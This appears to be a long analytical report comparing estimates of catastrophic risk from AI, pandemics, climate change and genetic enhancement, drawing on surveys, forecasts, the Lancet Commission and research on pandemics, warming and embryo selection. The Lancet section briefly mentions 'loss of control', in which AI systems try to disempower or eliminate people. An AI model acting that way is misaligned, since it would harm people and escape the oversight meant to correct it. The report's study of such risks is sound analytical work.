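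Some people who build AI give higher figures than the tournament's specialists. Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue their makers' goals. Anderson reports that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk gave a 20% chance of "annihilation". These figures are hard to compare with each other or with other estimates, because the three men answered different questions and Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that most people survive.

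### The view from Davos and Washington

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks 33 risks by a simple average of severity ratings from a survey of people in business, universities, governments and other organisations, carried out in August and September 2025. Of the 1,302 respondents whose answers were used, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 to 7.

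Respondents ranked extreme weather 4th over two years, infectious diseases 27th, and adverse outcomes of AI 30th. Over ten years, they ranked extreme weather 1st, followed by ecosystem collapse and critical changes to the Earth's systems, such as melting ice sheets. Infectious diseases rose to 22nd and AI to 5th, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists.

AI ranked higher on another question in the same survey, which asked respondents to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came 8th, chosen by 4% of respondents, which was 22 places above its two-year rank for severity. A very worried minority can raise a risk's rank more when each respondent picks one risk than when everyone's scores are averaged.

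The severity scale also stops at 7. A respondent who expects AI to end humanity can give it no higher score than someone who expects a bad decade of droughts can give drought. If only one respondent in ten feared extinction, their answers would hardly change the average. The Forum's ranking is good evidence of what influential people expect to have to deal with, but it was not designed to measure the chance of extinction.

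RAND, an American research organisation, prepared its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) for the US government after Congress required one by law. Its researchers reviewed the evidence on AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. They compared the likelihood and consequences of each risk, the quality of the evidence, and how the risk might change over the next decade. They did not combine these comparisons into a single ranking. The assessment therefore supports treating AI as a danger of the same general class as pandemics and climate change, but not placing it above them.

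The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that promotes international cooperation, published its *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026* in December 2025. According to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025), the report covers climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids, and AI only in military decision-making. It gives each danger a short overview and an article by a specialist, which suits explaining dangers better than scoring them. It has no chapter on natural pandemics, but this omission does not imply that they are harmless.

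### The Lancet Commission

A commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet presented the newest of these assessments in Berlin on 11 October 2026, after three years' work. The commission has 35 members, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. The commission measured threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

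The scores measure the health loss that better policy might prevent, not the total harm that each threat will do. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the commissioners modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst future for each threat from 2025 to 2100, and took the difference in expected DALYs. A disease that would kill just as many people under any policy would therefore score zero.

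They then sorted the threats into a pyramid. The top tier, for threats that could cause human extinction by 2100, contains only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI. The next tier contains 15 threats that could each cause at least a billion DALYs, including climate change and naturally occurring pandemics. By comparison, COVID-19 caused about 500 million.

CNN reported that the Commission aimed to prompt action, not to rank threats, although this arrangement may suggest that it ranked AI first and nuclear war second. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) quotes a sentence from the Commission's report that names AI before nuclear conflict but does not call AI the greater of the two.

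AI does not rank first when threats are measured in DALYs. Dockrill attributes 23.1 billion avoidable DALYs to obesity, poor diet and inactivity combined, the most of any of the 15 threats in the second tier. CNN puts malicious AI at about 10.4 billion and describes both natural pandemics and obesity as roughly similar. That doesn't fit Dockrill's figure for obesity, so the comparison with pandemics is probably loose too. Climate change scores far lower. The news report *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026) gives 1.89 billion as the number of DALYs avoided by holding warming to about 1.8 °C instead of 4.4 °C. That figure excludes the harm from the first 1.8 °C.

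The score for AI depends on forecasts, since no AI disaster on this scale has happened. The Commission drew on the 2022 tournament, and its choice of forecasters could matter a great deal. As a rough check that does not use the Commission's method, suppose extinction took 40 years of healthy life from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion years in total. With the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction, the expected loss is about 1.3 billion years, less than the Commission's figure for climate change. With the specialists' 3%, it is 9.6 billion, about five times the climate figure. The evidence does not show which group to believe, so it cannot settle whether AI or climate change has the larger expected loss.

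### Why the orders differ

| Source | Who judged | Question and period | Result for the dangers compared here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Participants at an Oxford conference | Chance of extinction before 2100 | AI 5%, engineered pandemic 2%, natural pandemic 0.05%; no question on climate |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years | AI 10%, engineered pandemics 3%, climate 0.1%, natural pandemics 0.01% |
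| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists | Chance of extinction by 2100 | AI first in both groups (0.4% and 3%), above engineered pathogens (0.01% and 1%) |
| RAND, 2024 | RAND researchers | Review of six hazards, with changes over the next decade | No single order |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2025 | Invited specialists | Essays on five dangers | No scores; AI only in military decisions |
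| *Global Risks Report 2026*, two years | 1,105 people who rated severity | Average severity to 2028, from 1 to 7 | Extreme weather 4th, infectious diseases 27th, AI 30th |
| *Global Risks Report 2026*, ten years | The same group | Average severity to 2036, from 1 to 7 | Extreme weather 1st, AI 5th, infectious diseases 22nd |
| Lancet Commission, 2026 | 35 commissioners, using models and forecasts | Extinction potential and avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 | AI in the top tier; natural pandemics and climate in the second |

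AI's rank seems to depend more on the question asked than on who answers it, and the same people can rank it differently without changing their minds about any fact. The Forum's respondents ranked AI 25 places higher over ten years than over two. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction. The Oxford participants moved AI from last to joint first as the death toll they were asked about rose.

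Climate change ranks differently across these sources because they count different harms. The Forum asked its respondents to consider the economy and the environment as well as people, and they put three environmental risks at the top of the ten-year list. The Lancet Commission counted only harm to health, and climate change ranked not far above the threshold for inclusion. Ord counted only the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which people could probably avoid even in a hotter world.

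The estimates in the table that rank AI first are not fully independent. Ord worked at the institute that ran the 2008 survey, and the Commission took its extinction forecasts for AI from the tournament. The estimates also cover danger from AI in general, most of which doesn't require robots. For example, a person could use AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system could attack a power grid. Apart from Ord's, the estimates measure deaths or lost health, so they can miss displacement.

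### What the missing entry means

Of the 33 risks in the Forum's survey, the closest to genetic enhancement is "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which covers biotechnology along with quantum computing, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces. Respondents ranked it last over two years and 25th over ten. But they may have been thinking of code-breaking computers, and the Forum's own chapter on frontier technology is about quantum computing, so the low rankings are weak evidence of how they see enhancement. In Ord's table, enhancement could only fall under his general entries for other or unforeseen dangers from human activity.

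Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask in their survey whether human enhancement might kill a million people, although they knew the subject well. Both had written about it before or around the time of the survey, largely in its favour. The omission is mild evidence that specialists saw little danger from enhancement before 2100, but people who hope for a technology may also be slow to list it as a threat.

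The Lancet Commission's criteria exclude some dangers. According to HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* (2026), a catastrophic threat had to be capable of causing at least a billion DALYs by 2100, there had to be enough data to model it, and policy had to be able to make a real difference. The commissioners left out mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Dockrill reports that they recognised its theoretical dangers but thought it too early to quantify them, because nobody has made such an organism. A population of greatly enhanced people doesn't exist either, so it would presumably be left out for the same reason.

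Even with perfect data, most of these measures would miss displacement by enhanced people. Most of the forecasts end by 2100, when someone born in 2030 will be 70, so a change that spreads from parents to children would have less than three generations to take effect. If enhanced people gradually replaced everyone else and lived longer in better health, the Commission's DALY-based method would also count fewer lost years and record the change as an improvement.

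The absence of genetic enhancement from these sources is therefore some reason to doubt that it will cause mass death this century. It is almost no evidence about later centuries, or about whether ordinary people would keep their place in the world. None of these sources contains an estimate that supports ranking enhanced people above pandemics.

### One pandemic, several possible entries

If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed a hundred million people, the disaster could count as a danger from AI, a pandemic, or both, and compilers have classified such disasters differently. The Lancet Commission placed bioweapons made with AI under malicious AI and listed naturally occurring pandemics separately. Its list of 17 threats has no obvious place for a plague that people engineered without AI. RAND grouped natural and engineered pandemics together. The Forum listed biological weapons,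 infectious diseases and AI separately, so its respondents could plausibly have counted the disaster under any of the three.

Counting pandemics engineered with AI's help as AI risks rather than pandemic risks can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic made with AI's help is 2%, the chance of one made without it is 1%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe that involves no pandemic is 2%. Only one of the three can happen, so the total risk is 5%. Engineered pandemics rank above AI, at 3% to 2%, if the AI-assisted pandemic counts as a pandemic risk, but below it, at 1% to 4%, if it counts as an AI risk.

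| Where the AI-assisted pandemic counts | AI | Engineered pandemics | Sum of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Under pandemics | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Under both | 4% | 3% | 7% |

AI ranks first under the first rule and second under the second, though the facts are the same in each row. Counting the shared disaster twice inflates the sum, but it is reasonable when deciding what to prevent, because blocking either the AI's help or the release of the virus would stop the disaster. Dockrill similarly warns that the Lancet figures overlap and cannot simply be added.

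The "malicious use" category also combines different threats. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the Commission's report as including "loss of control", in which AI systems themselves try to disempower or eliminate people, even if no human user is malicious. Only loss of control resembles displacement by machines, and the published score combines it with bioweapons and attacks on hospitals. The Commission also listed autonomous nuclear weapons as a danger of AI and the use of nuclear weapons by AI as a cause of nuclear war, so the same launch could count under both top-tier threats.

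Estimating how much AI changes another risk avoids some of this confusion. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, about the risk of a human-caused pandemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was a 0.3% chance each year. It rose to 1.5% if AI systems could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, which the Institute judged one system could already do. By this estimate, AI adds 1.2 percentage points of risk a year, which someone compiling a ranking could count once, under either AI or pandemics, depending on the ranking's purpose. The specialists thought that safeguards on AI systems and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

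## How bad could pandemics and climate change become?

A natural pandemic could kill more than a hundred million people, and climate change already kills hundreds of thousands a year through heat alone. Neither is likely to kill everyone. The hardest cases to judge are a disease designed to do harm and warming well beyond current forecasts, because nobody has lived through either.

### Three pandemics

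Historians usually estimate that the Black Death, a plague epidemic, killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 reached most of the world but killed a much smaller share of its population. Estimates of its death toll range from 20 million to 100 million. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) treat 32 million as a reliable figure in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*.

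According to the World Health Organization (WHO), countries reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19 between 2020 and 2023. The real toll was probably about three times as high. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths in those years, meaning deaths beyond the number expected from earlier trends. They include people who died of COVID-19 without being tested and people who died of other illnesses because hospitals could not treat them. In 2021, the worst year, there were 10.4 million excess deaths, nearly 18% more deaths than expected. These figures are estimates because only about a third of the world's deaths in 2023 were reported to the WHO with a cause, but the reported count of COVID-19 deaths is certainly too low.

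| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1347–1351 | About 25–40 million in Europe | A third to a half of Europe |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 20–100 million | 1–6% of the world |
| COVID-19, 2020–2023 | 22 million | 0.3% of the world |

By one estimate, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 32 million people. A pandemic that killed the same share of people today would kill about 140 million.

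### How often such pandemics happen

Marani and colleagues tried to work out how often to expect pandemics of different sizes. They measured each epidemic by its intensity, the share of the world's population that it killed per year:

intensity = deaths ÷ (world population × duration in years)

The researchers collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with death tolls for 182. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and drugs had begun to cut them short, so their figures describe how deadly diseases are without modern medicine. To estimate how often new epidemics begin now, they used the number recorded from 2000 to 2019.

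Very deadly epidemics are rarer in the data than mild ones, but near the upper end, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Many familiar quantities, such as height, vary much less, and no adult is ten times as tall as another.

At the recent rate of outbreaks, Marani and colleagues expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza about once every 400 years. That is a chance of 0.25% each year, or about 22% over a century.

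Their best-known result is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime, assuming nobody tries to contain it. They assumed that an uncontained COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people, which gives one such pandemic every 209 years. For the actual pandemic, they calculated an interval of 59 years from reported deaths. Excess deaths were much higher, at about 5.5 million a year, and with that number their formula gives roughly one such pandemic a century.

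Severe epidemics may be becoming more frequent. New diseases have been emerging more often since the 1940s, partly because people have changed the environments where they meet animals. Marani and colleagues think the rate could triple in the coming decades. If it did, an epidemic like the 1918 influenza would occur about every 127 years, and the chance of one in a given century would rise from 22% to about 55%.

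In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's people would now occur more than once every 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine or treatment took only a year to arrive. Such a pandemic would have to be nearly 90 times as intense as the deadliest in their data. The pattern may not extend to pandemics that intense, because a disease that kills so many people has trouble spreading.

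### Why natural diseases rarely wipe out a species

A pathogen, such as a virus or bacterium that causes disease, must reach new hosts before its present host dies or recovers. Early in an outbreak, the average number of people whom each patient infects is roughly:

reproduction number = new infections per day × days infectious

An outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and fades if the average is below one. Suppose each patient infects 0.3 people a day and stays infectious for ten days, infecting three others in total. If a deadlier strain spreads at the same daily rate but kills after two days, each patient infects only 0.6 others, and the strain dies out. Biologists call this a trade-off between lethality and spread. It doesn't make every disease mild, because the changes that make a pathogen deadlier sometimes also help it spread faster while the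 patient is alive.

In 1950, scientists in Australia released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits that caught it. Within a few years, milder strains had become common because rabbits infected with them lived longer and had more time to pass them on. The surviving rabbits also bred more resistant young. The virus killed an enormous number of rabbits, but Australia still has plenty of them.

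The trade-off has important exceptions. Killing its host doesn't hinder a pathogen that has already spread to others. Untreated HIV usually kills, but only after years in which the patient can infect others. COVID-19 spread partly through people who didn't yet feel ill. Mosquitoes can carry malaria away from a patient too weak to stand. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms but persists by spreading among animals. A disease that lives in a hardier species can even destroy a more vulnerable one. Biologists blame a skin fungus for the probable extinction of dozens of amphibian species, while some of the frogs that carry it are hardly harmed.

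Even a disease that escaped the trade-off would have difficulty killing everyone. If it infected everyone on Earth and killed 99.9% of them, about 8 million people would survive. It would also miss some people, because frightened people avoid one another and some communities can close their borders. American Samoa did this in 1918 and had no influenza deaths, while about a fifth of the people in neighbouring Western Samoa died. People also differ in inherited resistance. Epidemics, together with war and forced labour, may have killed nine-tenths of the Indigenous people of the Americas after 1492, but the survivors' descendants number in the tens of millions today.

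Survivors of such a plague might be unable to keep power stations or hospitals running, so a pandemic could cause lasting collapse without coming close to causing extinction. But Europe's recovery from the Black Death suggests that a society can lose a third of its people and rebuild.

### Pathogens that people design

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and death is often a side effect, but a person designing a weapon could make the pathogen deadly on purpose. It would need to succeed only once rather than persist for generations, so its designer might be able to combine properties that rarely occur together in nature. An attacker could also release it in several places at once, leaving governments less time to close borders. This is why forecasters give engineered pandemics a higher chance of causing extinction than natural ones.

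People have probably already caused one pandemic by accident. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, which is hard to explain if it had been evolving in the wild. Many virologists suspect a laboratory escape or a vaccine trial that went wrong. The pandemic was fairly mild, but a released virus can evidently spread worldwide before anyone knows its source.

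Deliberate attacks have been much less successful. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s apparently made nobody ill. An engineered pathogen would also face biological limits. A change that improves one property can weaken another, and milder variants could evolve and overtake the original as it spread. The limits on natural diseases therefore offer some reassurance about engineered ones, but they are far from a guarantee, because nobody knows whether a pathogen able to kill everyone is possible.

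### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

Groups like Aum Shinrikyo failed largely because the practical work was difficult, and many researchers fear that AI systems will help such people overcome that difficulty. By 2025, leading language models (AI systems that answer questions in text) were outperforming experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. But a written test doesn't show whether a beginner with a model's advice can do the laboratory work. Until recently, the few public studies of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer, or only short tasks.

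Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger randomised trial. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that represented the stages of making a virus, using a harmless one. One group could use only the ordinary internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous biological questions turned off.

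Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The AI group did slightly better on other measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

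Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help). Participants with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

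The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about today's models, because the ones it tested are now more than a year old and newer ones are considerably more capable. It also did not test whether AI helps people with laboratory training, who may be the more dangerous users. But a person who completed every task in the trial would still be a long way from causing a pandemic.

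The Forecasting Research Institute's specialists expected AI to raise pandemic risk fivefold, which is well above the upper end of the range that Hong and colleagues found for beginners. The specialists might still be right if AI helps experts more than beginners, or if it persuades more people to try. But a high test score alone now looks like weaker evidence of danger than it did in 2025.

### How much warming to expect

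The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4 °C since pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. Each year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an Emissions Gap Report, which projects future warming from what governments are doing and what they have promised. These are the figures from the 2026 edition, as given in the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026):

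| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8 °C |
| Carry out their climate pledges in full | 2.6 °C |
| Also meet their targets for net-zero emissions | About 2.1 °C |

A country reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. Even on the report's most ambitious path, warming would reach 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century before falling.

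The outlook has worsened slightly in a year. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries fully deliver their pledges and the same 2.8 °C under current policies. NDTV reports that the change came from the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and from upward revisions of past emissions.

Warming could be higher or lower than these figures even if governments behave as UNEP assumes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, considers warming of 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100 very likely in a scenario where emissions stay near present levels until the middle of the century. On current policies, warming would continue after 2100.

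### Deaths from heat

The best recent figures for heat deaths come from the Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health separate from the Lancet Commission on catastrophic threats. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Climate change puts SA’s young and old at greater risk* (2026), the 2026 review estimates that heat killed an average of 540,800 people a year between 2016 and 2023. It attributes about 370,000 of those yearly deaths to climate change. In 2023, heat killed a record 710,000 people, more than malaria or HIV did.

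The researchers calculated climate change's share by subtracting the heat deaths that would have happened without it, as Ollie Jay of the University of Sydney explained in The Straits Times' *Climate change must be declared ‘global health emergency’*. The same article puts total heat deaths over the eight years at three million. That is close to the number due to climate change, but the yearly average implies a total of about 4.3 million.

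The figures for heat deaths leave out deaths from floods, hunger and infectious disease, as well as any lives that milder winters save. The Lancet Countdown also attributes 2.73 million deaths a year to air pollution from fossil fuels. Burning less fuel would prevent many of these deaths, but climate change does not cause them, so adding them to the heat deaths would exaggerate the effect of warming.

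At the average rate for 2016 to 2023, heat from climate change would take about 60 years to kill as many people as COVID-19 killed in four. If the rate stayed the same until 2100, the total would be about 28 million. That is probably too low, since temperatures and the number of old people are both rising, although air conditioning and better warnings could save many lives. The WHO has long projected 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from hunger, malaria, diarrhoea and heat together, which is already lower than the new estimate for heat alone.

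### Changes that cannot easily be undone

Some parts of the climate system have tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change continues by itself or does not reverse when the temperature falls. Warming has probably passed one already. According to Qazinform's *World ‘very likely’ to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade*, the Earth is now too warm for most tropical coral reefs to survive, and ice sheets and the Amazon rainforest could suffer severe and lasting changes at less than 2 °C of warming.

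*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a model in which the West Antarctic ice sheet starts to retreat at about 2 °C of warming and would not return to its present extent even if the world cooled to today's temperature. In the same model, warming of 6 to 9 °C could eventually melt enough of the much larger East Antarctic ice sheet to raise the sea by more than 40 metres. Ice sheets melt over centuries or longer, so coastal cities would usually have time to move, at great cost. Some low-lying islands have less time. The sea may rise only 5 to 10 centimetres by 2050, but that would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific, according to a UNEP projection reported in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*.

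Other tipping points would add to the warming itself. Thawing Arctic soil releases carbon dioxide and methane, and a drier Amazon loses carbon through fire. Kemp and colleagues are especially concerned about cascades, in which crossing one threshold makes it easier to cross another. They also mention a simulation in which a type of low cloud that shades the oceans suddenly breaks up, adding about 8 °C of warming. That much warming would be a disaster on a scale humanity has never experienced, but the clouds broke up only when carbon dioxide reached nearly three times its present level. Current policies would not bring the world close to that level this century.

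### The argument over worst cases

Kemp and colleagues think climate researchers have neglected the most dangerous outcomes. They define extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100, and they cite a study which found that IPCC reports discuss such temperatures less than their likelihood justifies. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 had a section on more extreme effects or on wider crises such as famine and war. Kemp and colleagues blame this partly on the attention given to the Paris targets of 1.5 and 2 °C, and partly on scientists' fear of sounding alarmist.

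They also point to uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C, but Kemp and colleagues report an 18% chance that it is above 4.5 °C. This looks too high, because the IPCC's ranges imply a chance of roughly 17% that it is above 4 °C and 5% that it is above 5 °C. The chance that it is above 4.5 °C should therefore be nearer 10%, which is still far too high to ignore.

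In October 2022, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that extreme scenarios already receive too much attention. The two highest-emission scenarios, which many researchers now consider implausible, account for about half of scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. Kemp and colleagues had based their maps of future heat on another scenario that assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy. Burgess and colleagues considered warming of 2.1 to 3.5 °C more realistic, for which economists project losses of about 2% to 15% of the world's income in 2100. Most countries would still be much richer than they are today.

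They also argued that predictions of doom can do harm. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which proved exaggerated, contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, accepted that the highest emissions now look unlikely, but argued that temperatures could still reach the same levels if the Earth responded more strongly than expected or emissions continued for longer. They also argued that catastrophe doesn't require very high temperatures, because fragile societies might collapse under moderate warming. They listed five sources of risk: emissions, the Earth's response, the direct impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions. If each had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, they wrote, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be about 5%.

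The arithmetic is correct, since 1 − 0.99⁵ is about 0.05, but the 99% is an assumption, and so is the idea that a failure in any one of the five places would cause a catastrophe. High emissions, for example, would do limited damage if the Earth responded weakly and societies coped well. If a catastrophe required all five failures, and they were independent, the chance would be one in ten billion. The true chance is presumably between these figures, but that range is too wide to be much use.

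Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* claims that most estimates of worst-case warming by 2100 are now 3 °C or less, and that the death rate from extreme weather has fallen by a factor of at least 25 over the last century or so. The first claim is too strong, because UNEP's projection for current policies is already 2.8 °C and the IPCC's range for a middle scenario reaches 3.5 °C. An opposing post on Skeptical Science maintains that more than 4 °C cannot be ruled out. The fall in deaths is a better reason to be cautious about predicting collapse from moderate warming, since richer countries with weather forecasts and strong buildings have protected people remarkably well.

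Neither side claims that climate change will probably cause extinction. The case against extinction is strong because warming takes decades, which gives people time to move or adapt, and even a much hotter world would have habitable land at high latitudes and altitudes. People already live in the Sahara and the Arctic. To kill everyone, climate change would have to make every such place uninhabitable, either directly or by setting off another disaster. This fits Toby Ord's low estimate of the direct existential risk from climate change. Kemp and colleagues could fairly reply that few people have studied the question, so the lack of a known route to extinction is weaker evidence than it would be after a thorough search.

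### War, hunger and disease

Ord thought that climate change adds more existential risk by worsening other dangers than it does directly. He estimated its direct risk at 0.1% and total existential risk at 1 in 6. If climate change were responsible for even a hundredth of that total by worsening other dangers, its indirect contribution would be about 0.17%.

The effect on food is the easiest to trace. Heat and drought ruin harvests, and when harvests fail in several exporting regions at once, prices rise everywhere. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the four regions that produce most of the world's maize, the chance of production falling by more than 10% in a given year rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Farmers could plant different crops or move production elsewhere, but they would have to do so faster than the climate changed.

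Warmer and wetter conditions also allow disease-carrying insects to live in more places. NDTV's *Heat-Related Deaths Around The World Top Half A Million A Year* reports that the average potential for dengue fever to spread has risen by nearly half since the 1950s. Mosquito-borne diseases are unlikely to threaten civilisation, but climate change brings animals and people into new contact, which gives unfamiliar viruses more chances to infect humans. Some of the increase in new diseases that worries Marani and colleagues may therefore result from climate change, though clearing forests and farming animals also contribute.

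The link with war is the least certain. Kemp and colleagues say only that climate change is possibly a risk factor for conflict, especially where ethnic groups are already fighting. Drought can push people off their land and into competition with others, but wars have many causes, and a capable government can prevent a bad harvest from leading to one. The greater worry is unstable countries with dangerous weapons. Kemp and colleagues compared a map of today's fragile states with a projection for about 2070, when some two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, up from about 30 million now. The hot areas overlapped strikingly with fragile states, and the map also marked the capitals of nuclear powers and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The projection uses the high-emission scenario that Burgess and colleagues rejected, and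 today's fragile states may be stable by 2070, so the map shows where trouble could start but not how likely it is.

Climate change could also make other catastrophes harder to survive. After a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, people would need reliable harvests and working ports to recover. A hotter climate with higher seas would make both harder to restore.

### Past cases and present victims

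Researchers have evidence about pandemics and climate change that they lack for genetically enhanced people and AI-run robots. They can study hundreds of past epidemics and compare their forecasts with what happens next. They can measure global carbon dioxide emissions and estimate that every five years at the present rate adds about 0.1 °C to peak warming. They can also count victims. In 2023, even after the worst of the pandemic, there were still 3.3 million excess deaths, and climate change killed about half a million people through heat.

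There is much less historical evidence about the worst pandemics and the most extreme warming. The deadliest pandemic in Marani and colleagues' data killed about 2% of humanity, and the Earth has not stayed more than 2 °C warmer than its pre-industrial temperature for at least 2.6 million years, since long before our species existed. No engineered pathogen has caused a global catastrophe. Ranking an engineered plague above displacement by genetically enhanced people or AI-run robots means comparing two dangers without a precedent, although the plague would spread in ways that epidemiologists already understand.

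## How far and how fast could genetic enhancement change people?

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already pay a company to estimate which of their embryos is likely to become the most intelligent child. Choosing the best of ten would add perhaps three to seven IQ points on average. Editing hundreds of genes in a single embryo, or breeding several generations of embryos in a laboratory, could in theory add far more. The "superhumans" that Hawking imagined would probably require one of these two methods, but nobody is known to have made a baby with either.

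### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfer one embryo to the womb. Clinics have tested embryos for single-gene diseases for more than two decades. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, so companies that predict it use a polygenic score, which adds up their small effects. Researchers build such a score by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, the company calculates the scores, and the parents choose which embryo to transfer.

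The gain is the difference between the chosen embryo's expected IQ and the average for all the couple's embryos:

average gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, which means that about two-thirds of people have IQs within 15 points of the average of 100. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts among unrelated people. The formula divides R² by 2 because parents can choose only among their own embryos, and only half of the variation in the score lies between siblings. E(n) is the expected highest of n random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

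With ten embryos and a score that predicts 5% of the variation, the gain is √(0.05 ÷ 2) × 15 × 1.54, or about 3.7 points.

| Embryos | R² = 5% | R² = 10% | R² = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 6.0 points | 8.4 points | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 | 7.7 points | 10.9 points | 15.4 points |

Increasing the number of embryos a hundredfold only about doubles the gain, and a typical IVF cycle yields about five. The formula overestimates the gain because it assumes that every embryo could become a healthy baby and that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers.

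Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* by recombining real adults' DNA on a computer to simulate the children they might have had. The best score they could build predicted 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Choosing the top-scoring embryo gained about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten, slightly less than the formula gives.

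They also looked at 28 large families with grown children, and asked what would have happened if the parents had chosen by a genetic score for height. Height is much easier to predict than IQ, but the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the average of the siblings in five.

Scores for intelligence have improved since then. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes a score that predicted 16.4% of the variation in a reasoning test among unrelated people. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, its effect was 88% as large. With these figures, the formula gives a gain of about 5.8 points from choosing among ten embryos. The test was short and therefore imprecise, which makes the score look less accurate than it is. Correcting for this raises the gain to about 7.3 points. The researchers have kept the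 details of the score secret because it is part of a commercial product, so nobody else can fully check its accuracy.

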